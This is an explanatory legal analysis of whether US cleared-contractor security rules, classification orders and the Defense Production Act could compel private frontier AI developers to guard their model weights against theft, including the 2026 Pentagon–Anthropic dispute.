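# Legal authority to impose cleared-contractor security duties on private AI developers

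## What cleared contractors must do and why the duties bind them

Companies that work with US classified information must guard it under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which an executive order established in January 1993. The program's operating manual, the NISPOM, governs who may run a company's security, what information each employee may see, how much influence foreign investors may have and when the government may inspect the company. These rules apply to firms that hold classified information, and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may hold none.

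Suppose an AI developer sells its model to businesses and the public and has never signed a classified contract. Its servers hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and a foreign intelligence service wants a copy. Whether the US government can order the company to protect the weights the way a defense contractor protects secrets depends less on how harmful the theft would be than on where the contractor's duties come from. Contractors take on most of those duties by agreeing to them in writing.

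### Why people want weights guarded

Weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The size of the file offers little protection. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under half an hour. The thief avoids the cost of training and any restrictions the developer places on its customers.

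The political scientist Arnold (2025) argued in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that commercial companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state. Arnold relied on an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000 and Chinese-made parts that could provide a back door. As Arnold describes the report, Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including model weights. Arnold also argued that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months.

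That claim is qualified by "probably", and the one criminal case that Arnold cited, an indictment over Google's AI technology, is not a proven theft of frontier weights by a state. In 2026, US agencies publicly described a different kind of copying. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that China-based companies were distilling American models, which means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found, in a joint report that November, that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Clearances and locked rooms do little against distillation, because it can be done through the same interface that paying customers use. They work against someone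 who breaks into the network or gets hired and could steal the model itself.

Developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, as opponents of new duties argue, but only up to what the weights are worth to the company. The company would not bear the further loss to national security if the weights were stolen, and this is most of the argument for compulsion.

### The duties one by one

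The NISPOM has been a federal rule since December 2020, and its current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations as *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Five agencies, chiefly the Defense Department, supervise companies under it. The department's industrial security arm is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

A company first needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may receive classified information. To qualify, the company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and need classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose. The clearance covers only access, so the company needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

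The company must also name a senior management official with ultimate authority over the facility, a facility security officer, and an official who runs the insider-threat program. The government investigates and clears each of them, and all must be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. Anyone else who holds a majority stake, or who can influence the company's management or its classified work, must either obtain a clearance or be formally excluded from classified information by a board resolution. At a frontier developer, this rule could cover founders and large investors.

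Other employees need a clearance only if their work requires classified information. The company must keep the number of cleared employees to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of them. The government's vetting can include a polygraph and continues after an employee is cleared. Each employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. Noncitizens can get at most a limited authorization, which never covers Top Secret material, and only in rare cases where they have urgently needed skills and no suitable citizen is available. If a developer applied this standard to everyone who works with its weights, the citizenship rule alone could exclude many of its foreign researchers from that work.

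The limits on foreign ownership, control or influence begin with a form on which the company discloses its foreign ties. The government then asks whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. If so, the company must reduce that power or go without a clearance. The remedy depends on how much of the company the foreign investor controls:

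| Foreign investor's position | Measure that may be enough | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor has no access to classified information |
| Right to a board seat, without control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority; the most sensitive information generally needs a further government finding |
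| Effective ownership or control, with fuller separation | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens exercise the owner's votes, and the company keeps full eligibility for classified work |

These arrangements also include plans to keep networks and work areas separate from the foreign owner. The company must tell the government when it starts negotiating a sale or merger with a foreign buyer.

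The insider-threat program requires the company to gather and report signs that one of its people may do harm. Cleared employees take insider-threat training every year. The company monitors what users do on classified computer systems, and users accept that the results may be used against them in criminal or disciplinary proceedings.

Contractors must report much more than breaches. A contractor must write to the FBI about actual or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its sites, and must tell its supervising agency about suspicious contacts, changes of ownership and adverse information about cleared employees. When classified information may have leaked, the contractor must open an inquiry at once, report promptly if the inquiry confirms the loss or suspicion, and later file a final report naming whoever was primarily responsible. The Code of Federal Regulations cites a 1967 appeals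 court decision, *Becker v. Philco*, for the point that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over reports the rule requires. A developer that voluntarily made similar reports about its staff might not have that protection.

Computer systems need government approval before they handle classified information. The company categorizes each system by the harm a breach would do, selects and installs security controls, tests them and certifies the result. The supervising agency then decides whether to authorize the system. Monitoring continues after authorization, and significant changes may require a new authorization. This could be one of the more expensive duties for a training cluster that engineers constantly reconfigure.

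Finally, the government inspects the company as often as the supervising agency chooses, usually with notice but sometimes without. Inspectors may examine employees and all areas and containers under the company's control. During an investigation, the company must arrange private interviews with staff and hand over personnel and security records. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify in writing that it has done so.

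Nearly all these duties concern classified information. "Need to know" means a need to know something classified, and the rule defines an "insider" as a member of a cleared contractor's personnel. To protect unclassified weights in the same way, a government would therefore have to rewrite the duties as well as extend them to new companies.

### How a company comes under the duties

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. As DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External* explains, a government contracting office or an already cleared prime contractor must sponsor the company and justify its need for classified information. DCSA then checks that the need is real and arises from work on a classified contract.

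Before it receives its clearance, the company signs a security agreement, DD Form 441. In the March 2020 edition (Department of Defense, 2020), the company agrees to maintain security controls that meet the NISPOM and to let government representatives review them at reasonable intervals. It also agrees in advance to revisions of the manual that the government considers necessary for national security. The agreement does not make the government liable for the cost, although other contracts may cover it. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' written notice, but the terms stay in force for as long as the company possesses classified information.

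In its *Supporting Statement* (2025), written to justify the form's paperwork, the Department of Defense says the agreement is legally binding but signing it is voluntary. A contractor that refuses to sign does not get a clearance. "Contractors are not obligated to work for the government," the department wrote. It counted 3,291 signings a year, at an estimated 14 minutes each.

The contract repeats the obligation through a standard clause in the government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.204-2 Security Requirements* (2021). The clause requires the contractor to comply with the security agreement and the NISPOM, but it applies only so far as the contract involves access to classified information. DD Form 254, the contract security classification specification, identifies the classified parts of the work and how the contractor must treat them. Under the Federal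 Acquisition Regulation, the contracting officer or another authorized agency representative approves the form. A contractor that thinks the government has classified something wrongly can challenge the decision and eventually appeal to an interagency panel, but it must protect the information in the meantime. The developer in the example has no Form 254, so it has no list of what it would have to protect.

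The main sanction for a contractor that falls short follows from the same bargain. The supervising agency can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. The agency can also revoke the clearance, and the contractor must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Separate criminal laws punish disclosing secrets, but they too apply only when there is protected information to disclose. Revocation can ruin a firm that depends on classified work. It would do much less harm to a frontier developer whose revenue comes from private customers, and none to one that never had a clearance.

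### Four ways to bind a private firm

US law has four ordinary ways of putting a duty like this on a private company. Congress can impose it directly by statute, as the Atomic Energy Act does for Restricted Data. This is information about nuclear weapons and related subjects, which the act protects from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. Congress can also authorize an agency to make rules, which bind everyone within their scope whether they agree or not. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's power to make rules with the force of law must come from Congress.

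A contract binds the company because the company accepted it, and only on the terms it accepted. A license condition is less voluntary, because the law forbids the activity without a license and the licensing agency attaches conditions to its permission. The company can refuse those conditions only by giving up the activity, whereas a company that refuses a government contract can still sell to everyone else. Federal law requires no license to train an AI model, so agencies currently have no general license to which they could attach security conditions.

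An executive order binds agencies because the president supervises them. It binds a private firm only when the president is using a power supplied by a statute or the Constitution, or when agencies put its terms into their contracts and licenses. The NISP works mostly through such agreements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.402 General* describes Executive Order 12829, issued in 1993, as creating a program for classified information released to the government's contractors, licensees and grantees. The order directs the agencies, the agencies write the NISPOM into their agreements, and the companies sign. Companies must still sign even though the NISPOM has been published as a federal rule, because the rule defines a "contractor" as an entity that the government has already found eligible for classified information.

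### The main answers

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the president can act, and that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prioritize defense orders and gather information from industry, to seek reports on how developers protected their weights. Khawam (2026) supports export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, but mainly for models whose weights the developer publishes, and only if the government applies the controls at the right points. The Defense Department's established method is to set contract conditions, and it could also write security terms into unclassified AI purchases if the developer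 wants the sale. Defense agencies already use secrecy orders, which forbid disclosing an invention described in a patent application, and the same power could cover some AI inventions. Arnold wants a new classification system that would make high-risk models and the methods for building them state secrets and require federal vetting of the people who work on them. The sponsors of frontier-AI bills in Congress want a new statute, which could bind a developer without its consent and without a creative reading of an older law.

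## Whether the existing industrial security order reaches firms without classified contracts

Executive Order 12829, which President George H. W. Bush signed on January 6, 1993, established the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). The order covers licensees and grantees as well as contractors, and since 2015 it has included a way for companies without classified contracts to enter the program. Neither provision covers the model weights of an unwilling frontier developer. The main obstacle is a separate order, Executive Order 13526, which limits what officials may classify.

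### Contractors, licensees and grantees

Under the National Archives' *Executive Order 12829* (1993), the program protects federal classified information "released to contractors, licensees, and grantees of the United States Government." A developer that sells ordinary chatbot subscriptions to an agency is a contractor in the plain sense, and one that takes research money from a science agency is a grantee. Neither role alone brings a developer into the program, because Bush's order concerns only arrangements that "require access to classified information."

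The word "released" further limits the order to information that the government passes to a company, whereas a developer makes its own weights. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NISPOM also covers information that contractors develop themselves, but only if it is classified.

The order also covers "prospective" and "former" contractors. A prospective contractor is one that is bidding or negotiating, since the manual applies during those phases. A developer therefore does not become one merely because the Pentagon might someday want its model. A former contractor must protect the classified material it still holds.

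The best support for a broader reach is a catch-all sentence in the NISPOM. It extends the rule to "any other situation" in which a contractor receives classified information that needs protection, even outside a contract, license, certificate or grant. But it applies only if someone has furnished classified information and the recipient is a "contractor" in the rule's narrow sense. The sentence therefore fits a cleared company that receives a classified document outside any contract much better than it fits a company with no clearance and no classified information.

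"Licensee" is the loosest of the three terms, because the order defines it only as a current, prospective or former licensee of a US agency. An export license from the Commerce Department would not bring a developer under the order, even though the definition, read literally, could include such a developer. Like the chatbot subscription, the license gives the developer no access to classified information. The order's drafters more likely had in mind firms such as those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses, and they gave that commission a role in writing the manual.

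The term "licensee" would fit AI developers more naturally if they needed a license to train frontier models. If that license required a developer's executives to attend classified briefings on foreign hackers, the NISP would protect what they heard there, but not the model's weights. The licensing agency would have to write a duty to protect the weights into the license itself, and an agency with the power to do that would not need the 1993 order.

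The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018) sets out the government's directive to agencies, which defines agreements broadly to include certificates and memoranda of understanding. The NISPOM adds cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory contributes staff or equipment but no money. A developer could therefore enter the program through a research partnership without selling the government anything, but only if it agreed to the partnership and the laboratory shared classified information.

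The order's inspection clause concerns inspections of contractors, licensees and grantees. It allows direct inspection under "a contract, license, grant, or regulation," so a regulation can govern how inspectors treat those firms, but the word "regulation" does not extend the clause to other firms. An agency would also need authority from Congress to write a rule that bound other firms.

### The 2015 route for critical infrastructure

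Before 2015 the order gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) no role (National Archives, earlier version). President Barack Obama added one on February 13, 2015, in *Executive Order 13691* (govinfo), which encouraged companies to share information about cyber threats. The government often learned about those threats from classified sources, and many of the companies under attack were banks and utilities with no classified contract. Obama had already directed DHS in a 2013 order (govinfo) to extend a voluntary program that passed classified threat information to infrastructure companies.

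The 2015 order put DHS in charge of the part of the NISPOM that covers information sharing under a critical infrastructure program. It let DHS decide which companies and employees in the program could see classified information. It also let DHS inspect participants or arrange for another agency to do so.

The resulting Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program is open to private companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The eCFR gives banks and power plants as examples. A company can use the program only if it does not need to store classified information, has no other agreement that requires access to it, and does not already hold a clearance. An executive signs a security agreement with DHS, and the company names a cleared point of contact.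 DHS takes on duties like those of a facility security officer under *§ 117.22*, the NISPOM's section on the program, as reprinted by CustomsMobile.

A frontier developer might qualify if DHS accepted that its data centers or services were critical infrastructure. The 2015 order also encouraged companies to form information-sharing organizations around a sector, a region or "any other affinity," so several developers could form their own. DHS can sign voluntary agreements with these organizations and decide whether their members are eligible for clearances.

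None of this would oblige a developer to join, and Obama said he did not intend to regulate. The 2015 order gives agencies no authority over the security of critical infrastructure beyond what they had under existing law. The program also protects the government's threat information after a company's employees have seen it, not the developer's weights. A developer that joined might learn that a foreign service was trying to steal its weights and decide to secure them better, but the agreement to protect the briefing would not require it to.

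The program's threat briefings might still persuade a developer to spend more on security than its commercial interests alone would justify, and DHS could reach companies that would never want defense work. But a developer that later took a classified contract would no longer qualify for the program and would have to go through the ordinary clearance process.

### What the government may classify

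The NISP protects only classified information, so a government that could classify a developer's weights would have gone a long way toward bringing them inside. Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in December 2009, sets four conditions for a first decision to classify. They appear in its opening part, which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints:

1. An official with classification authority makes the decision.
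2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or has it under its control.
3. It belongs to one of eight listed categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Frontier weights could probably meet three of these conditions. One category covers scientific, technological and economic matters relating to national security, and an official could describe the damage if a hostile state obtained a model that finds software vulnerabilities. The second condition is harder to meet, and it is difficult to treat as a technicality because the official text on govinfo includes the same limit in its definition of "information."

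The government does not own weights trained with private money, did not produce them and did not have them produced on its behalf. They could therefore meet the ownership condition only if they are under the government's "control," which the order does not define. A broad reading might treat the power to regulate something as control over it, so that a model would be under officials' control if they could restrict its export. But that reading would also let officials classify the technical secrets of almost any regulated industry, and the ownership condition would exclude very little.

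The Defense Department's own instructions suggest that export control does not supply the "control" needed to classify information. *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), last changed in January 2025, covers independent research by people who had no access to related classified information. Officials may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the researcher asks for classification. If the researcher refuses to go through the clearance process and the government acquires no such interest, the information stays unclassified. Officials may then consider other controls, and the manual gives export control as an example. The department therefore treats export control as an alternative to classification.

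A developer could keep ownership of its weights and use the researcher's option to ask the government to classify them. It would then have to accept the consequences for its staff and customers, which would be severe for a model sold to the public.

The NISPOM's test for information a contractor creates outside a classified contract is stricter. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, the information must incorporate classified information the contractor had already received, and it must also be at least partly owned by the government, produced by or for the government, or under government control. Weights trained with private money on public and licensed text would fail both parts. The section lists one exception, Restricted Data, which the Energy Department may classify even when private researchers generate it.

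A NASA rule covers a related case, in which a company sends the agency a sensitive proposal that NASA decides not to fund. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 1203.405* (1979), NASA officials may conclude that the proposal would merit classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction." They then tell the company why, if they can, and instruct it to protect the proposal while an interested agency gives an advisory opinion. The wording implies that information can be dangerous enough to classify yet outside the government's jurisdiction.

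**Weights fine-tuned on classified data.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of material. If an agency supplies intelligence reports for this, the new weights may retain parts of the reports, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat them. Derivative classification under Executive Order 13526, which covers putting already classified information into a new form, fits this case reasonably well. A developer working under a classified contract also produces the modified weights for the government. Those weights would very likely be classified, even though neither the order nor the NISPOM mentions weights.

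The original weights would not change status, because the developer still has a copy that was never trained on the reports. Sometimes engineers store the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file that is used with the original model. In that case, the file and the combined system could be classified while the base model remained an ordinary commercial product. It becomes harder to keep the classified and commercial models separate if engineers use the classified model's answers to train the next commercial one. Classified information could then reach the new weights indirectly, and the company would have trouble showing that it had not.

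One could also argue that a model is a classifiable compilation because it condenses an enormous amount of public text. Officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. But the compilation must also meet the order's other standards, including the second condition, government ownership or control.

Government testers who query a model through the developer's interface never receive its weights, but they do produce a report, and the government plainly owns its own findings. A finding that the model could disable a power grid might fall under the order's category for the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. Officials could classify the report, and the developer might then need a clearance to read findings about its own product. If the developer hands over the weights for testing, the government physically controls that copy, but this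 is a weak basis for classifying the identical file on the developer's servers, where the government has acquired no rights.

An agency that buys a license to use a model gets permission to run it, but it would be odd to call an ordinary software license a proprietary interest in the weights. An exclusive license, or a contract that gave the government part ownership, would make a stronger case. If the government instead licenses the developer to operate, it regulates the company's property without acquiring any of it. A model that an agency pays a developer to train from scratch is the easy case, because the developer produces it for the government.

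### The clause that disappeared in 1982

In June 1978, President Jimmy Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (American Presidency Project) limited the government's power to classify private research. Section 1-603 covered products of non-government research that did not incorporate or reveal classified information to which the developer had prior access. Officials could not classify such a product "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in the product." The order did not change the separate law on patent secrecy.

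That clause would nearly settle the question for weights trained with private money, because Carter's order would have required the government to acquire an interest in the weights before classifying them. The government could not argue that regulation, testing or mere possession of a copy amounts to control.

The clause lasted less than four years. President Ronald Reagan revoked the order in April 1982, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Executive Order 12065* (1978). He replaced it with Executive Order 12356, which IPMall lists under the wrong number as *Executive Order 12352 re Classifications of National Security Information* (1982). The new order kept the ban on classifying basic research with no clear link to national security but dropped the clause on private products. President Barack Obama did not restore the clause in 2009.

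The government could argue that Reagan removed the clause to give officials more freedom, and that "control" should now be read more broadly. A developer could answer that the ownership condition already has the same effect as the clause. The developer's argument is stronger, mainly because the Defense Department's manual still uses Carter's phrase "proprietary interest" and the NISPOM still treats prior access as relevant. But these are agency rules, and the department could revise its manual without going to Congress. A developer relying on the manual therefore has less protection than the 1978 order would have given.

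### A developer with a classified contract

A frontier developer that agrees to run its model for an intelligence agency on a classified network will have a clearance, signed security terms and a list of what it must protect. Its corporate structure partly determines how much of the company these duties cover.

If a division does the classified work, the home office must hold a clearance at least as high as the division's. If a separate subsidiary does it, the government processes parent and subsidiary separately under the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. When the subsidiary will perform all the classified work, the government may exclude the parent from classified information instead of clearing it. A developer that wants to keep its commercial business separate from classified work would therefore have good reason to form a subsidiary.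 The agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract.

| Part of the business | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary's classified network, and the agency's secret prompts and files | Inside the program |
| Staff who need to see that material | Inside; they need personal clearances |
| Copy of the model fine-tuned on secret files | Inside, very probably as classified information |
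| Parent company and its executives | Cleared, or formally excluded from access |
| Original weights on the parent's commercial servers | Outside, unless the contract gives the government an interest in them |

The commercial weights fall outside the industrial security order because they existed before the contract and contain nothing the government supplied. They also fall outside the lesser category of "controlled unclassified information." The Code of Federal Regulations excludes from that category any information in a private company's own systems that did not come from an agency and was not created or held for one.

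Some rules for cleared companies extend slightly beyond classified work. The duty to report espionage to the FBI covers all of a cleared company's sites, so it could include an attempt to steal commercial weights. Inspectors may look inside containers not authorized for classified material, with a company representative present. The insider-threat program can consider harm to the company's own information, but only to the extent that the harm affects the company's obligations to protect classified information.

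A cleared developer can also have duties over material it creates outside its classified contract. If it believes the material may deserve classification, it must protect the material as if it were already classified and submit it to an interested agency. This could apply to a dangerous capability that commercial researchers discover by accident. However, the duty depends on the company's belief, and if the government does not own or control the material, the agency will normally have to return it unclassified.

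The government can require locked rooms and cleared staff for its copy of a model, while a nearly identical copy sits on commercial servers under whatever protection the company chose. A spy would have to attack the classified network to get the agency's secrets, but could target the commercial copy to get the model alone.

### Whether a president could rewrite the orders

A president can amend or replace both orders without a vote in Congress. Presidents have revised the classification rules several times since 1978 and amended the industrial security order too. A new order could delete the ownership condition or add "developers of frontier AI models" to the list of contractors, licensees and grantees.

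The deletion would change what officials could classify, but it would do much less to change what an unwilling company had to do. The sanctions in Executive Order 13526, as published on govinfo, apply to government employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They include reprimand, suspension without pay and loss of access to classified information, though losing access would not affect a developer that has never had it. Some criminal laws refer to classified information, so classification could create legal risk, but it would not by itself require the company to clear its staff or admit inspectors.

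Congress has required the president to set rules for access to classified information, but the statute does not extend the industrial security order to firms without classified contracts. The U.S. Code's *§ 435. Procedures* (1996) makes the rules binding on the departments, agencies and offices of the executive branch, and does not list private companies.

The need-to-know rule also makes classification a poor fit for a commercial product. Under Executive Order 13526, a person has a need to know only if they require access to perform or assist in an authorized *governmental* function. An engineer who improves a model for paying customers performs no such function. Unless the president rewrote that definition as well, classifying the weights could make the developer's ordinary work on its own product unauthorized.

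Amending the industrial security order to cover developers would raise a similar problem. Agencies would have to follow the new text, but their inspectors would still need a statute or the owner's consent to enter a data center. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of private steel mills, which Congress had not authorized. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), it refused to assume that the government had authorized clearance procedures that denied a contractor's employee a fair hearing.

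A rewritten order could still help by opening the DHS program to developers that already hold clearances or need to store threat reports, and by directing the department to seek promises about model weights in the agreements that developers sign. Agencies with money from Congress could also negotiate for part ownership of particular models, which would satisfy the existing test as written. The developer would have to agree in each case.

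## The case for using the Defense Production Act

A president cannot bind an unwilling developer by rewriting executive orders, so he or she needs a statute. The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, may be the broadest one available. Unlike the industrial security program, it applies to companies that have never agreed to work for the government.

The best argument for using the Act to protect model weights rests on a clause in Title I, which covers priorities and allocations. The clause lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A data center is a facility, and running a model for customers is a service. On this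 reading, the president could let a developer keep using data centers and running models for customers on condition that it protects its weights as a cleared contractor protects classified information.

Recent practice supports a broad reading of "national defense." In October 2026, President Trump invoked the Act to raise oil production after determining that energy shortfalls were a defense risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Keeping a foreign intelligence service away from a model that can find flaws in military software is, if anything, closer to defense than raising oil production is. The Act also lets officials move quickly, because its regulations are exempt from the usual rulemaking statute and officials can waive the Act's own 30-day comment period in urgent cases. Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything it does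 to comply with an order.

The Act lets the president prioritize orders, allocate resources and demand information for these purposes. The difficulty is that it gives the president no general power to order a company to protect its own property.

### An act that expires on December 11

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law changed that date to December 11, 2026, and made no other change to the Act, according to the Congressional Record text on govinfo. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the president signed the law on September 2. The Act is still in force in the first week of December, but most of it expires within days. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) reported that by November 30 Congress had not settled the spending deal, also due on December 11, or the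 annual defense policy bill. Last year's defense bill included the Act's previous extension.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place orders under rated contracts already awarded. Agencies could not impose a rated contract on a developer that had never held one until Congress renewed the Act.

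A longer renewal could come with narrower powers. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031, but the bill had no Senate companion as of August. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president use Title I's priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present the president needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The new limit would be modest in practice, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency, but the president would have to declare one, or tie the order to one already in force, before using the power to protect model weights from theft.

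### A duty to report

A duty to answer questions is the easiest to defend of all the duties the Act might support. Section 705 lets the president obtain information by regulation or subpoena, require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act, and the section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure no agency already has adequate data. A company can ask the government to keep its answers confidential.

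President Biden used this power in October 2023. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The companies had to report their training plans, who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected the weights physically and digitally. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

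Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required companies to notify the department each quarter if they were training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. A company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, including some about the security of the model's weights. Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

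Neither the order nor the proposed rule set a standard of protection. A developer that kept its weights on a poorly secured server and truthfully reported this would have complied. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule, and no court ruled on Biden's use of the Act.

The order still matters as a precedent. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the order makes it harder for a developer to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. He also noted that Republicans had called even this modest use "overreach." The critics have a point about the order's form, because a study of an industry normally ends, whereas quarterly reports with no end date look more like supervision. Commerce would have to explain how each question helped it administer the Act. It has a fair answer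 for questions about model weights, because a model that a foreign state has copied or tampered with may be less useful to the military.

A new reporting rule could go further than Biden's. Commerce could ask developers about foreign investors, insider-threat programs and suspected break-ins, much as the government asks cleared contractors under the NISPOM, and could send officials to inspect data centers. The government would then learn much of what it learns from cleared contractors without having to clear anyone, but the rule would not require developers to fix the problems officials found.

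A person who willfully refuses to comply with section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum penalties under Title I are the same. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

### A duty to supply

Title I contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. Under section 101, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511, the president can require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of its other work. The government does this by placing a rated order. Commerce's rules, in 15 CFR Part 700, create two ratings, "DX" and "DO". DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. A company that needs parts or services to fill a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers.

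Rozenshtein says that agencies routinely use this power, including for software and information technology services. The Interior Department's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, adopts procedures for the department's own rated and allocation orders for energy. An agency could plainly use a rated order to get priority over other customers for a model that the developer already sells.

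Suppose the Pentagon wants more than priority over a developer's other customers. It sends a rated order to a developer that holds no clearance, asking it to run its best commercial model on a classified network and fine-tune a copy on secret files.

The order must be in writing and carry a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the rules apply. The developer has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It may not charge the government higher prices or impose different terms than it does for comparable unrated orders.

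Unless Commerce directs otherwise, section 700.13 allows a company to reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. The developer sells access to its model over the internet and has never installed it on a classified network, so it could argue that the Pentagon wants a different service. It may also reject the order if the buyer will not meet the developer's regular terms of sale. The Pentagon would answer that it wants the same model in a different location, and could ask Commerce to override both objections.

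Even after an override, the developer could not start work, because it may not receive the secret files until it has a facility clearance. To get one, it must sign a security agreement that the Defense Department describes as voluntary. The government could sponsor the company and argue that refusing to sign amounts to willfully refusing a rated order. That would make it a crime punishable by prison to refuse an agreement the department calls voluntary, and no clear text in the DPA supports this. Commerce's rules also require a company to reject an order it cannot fill by the delivery date and to offer the earliest date it can meet. A developer with large foreign investors might need many months to satisfy the clearance rules, in which case it would have to reject an urgent order and propose a later date.

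If the company accepts, the order can carry security terms. A rated order is still a contract, so the standard security clause would bring the classified work under the NISPOM. As with any classified contract, the NISPOM would not cover the original weights on the developer's commercial servers.

The Pentagon might therefore add a separate term requiring the company to guard every copy of the model. Its best justification would be that a thief could study the commercial copy to find ways to attack the nearly identical military one. This is a serious argument, and it connects the term to what the government is buying. But the developer's regular terms of sale contain no promise about how it stores its other copies, so it could refuse the term unless Commerce overrode the refusal. In court, the developer would also argue that protecting a file for other customers does not count as performing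 the government's order. Even if the Pentagon won, the duty would normally last only as long as the contract.

The statutory text quoted by the Department of the Interior also excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power. The exclusion does not stop a defense contract from requiring cleared staff, but it makes the power an awkward basis for deciding whom a developer may employ on its commercial work.

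### The threat against Anthropic

The government came close to testing Title I on a frontier developer in February 2026. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Rozenshtein recounts, Hegseth threatened to use the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed in its existing contract with Anthropic not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

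It was unclear whether Hegseth wanted only to remove the limits from the contract or also to make Anthropic retrain the model without its built-in restrictions. If he wanted only the contract change, the government could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its usage limits were part of the service and that it didn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favored the government.

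Retraining would be harder to compel, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security, have said the Act can require a company to accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees. According to Rozenshtein, Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant the Act to go that far, and that it did not. The Act's text gives the government some support, because its definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

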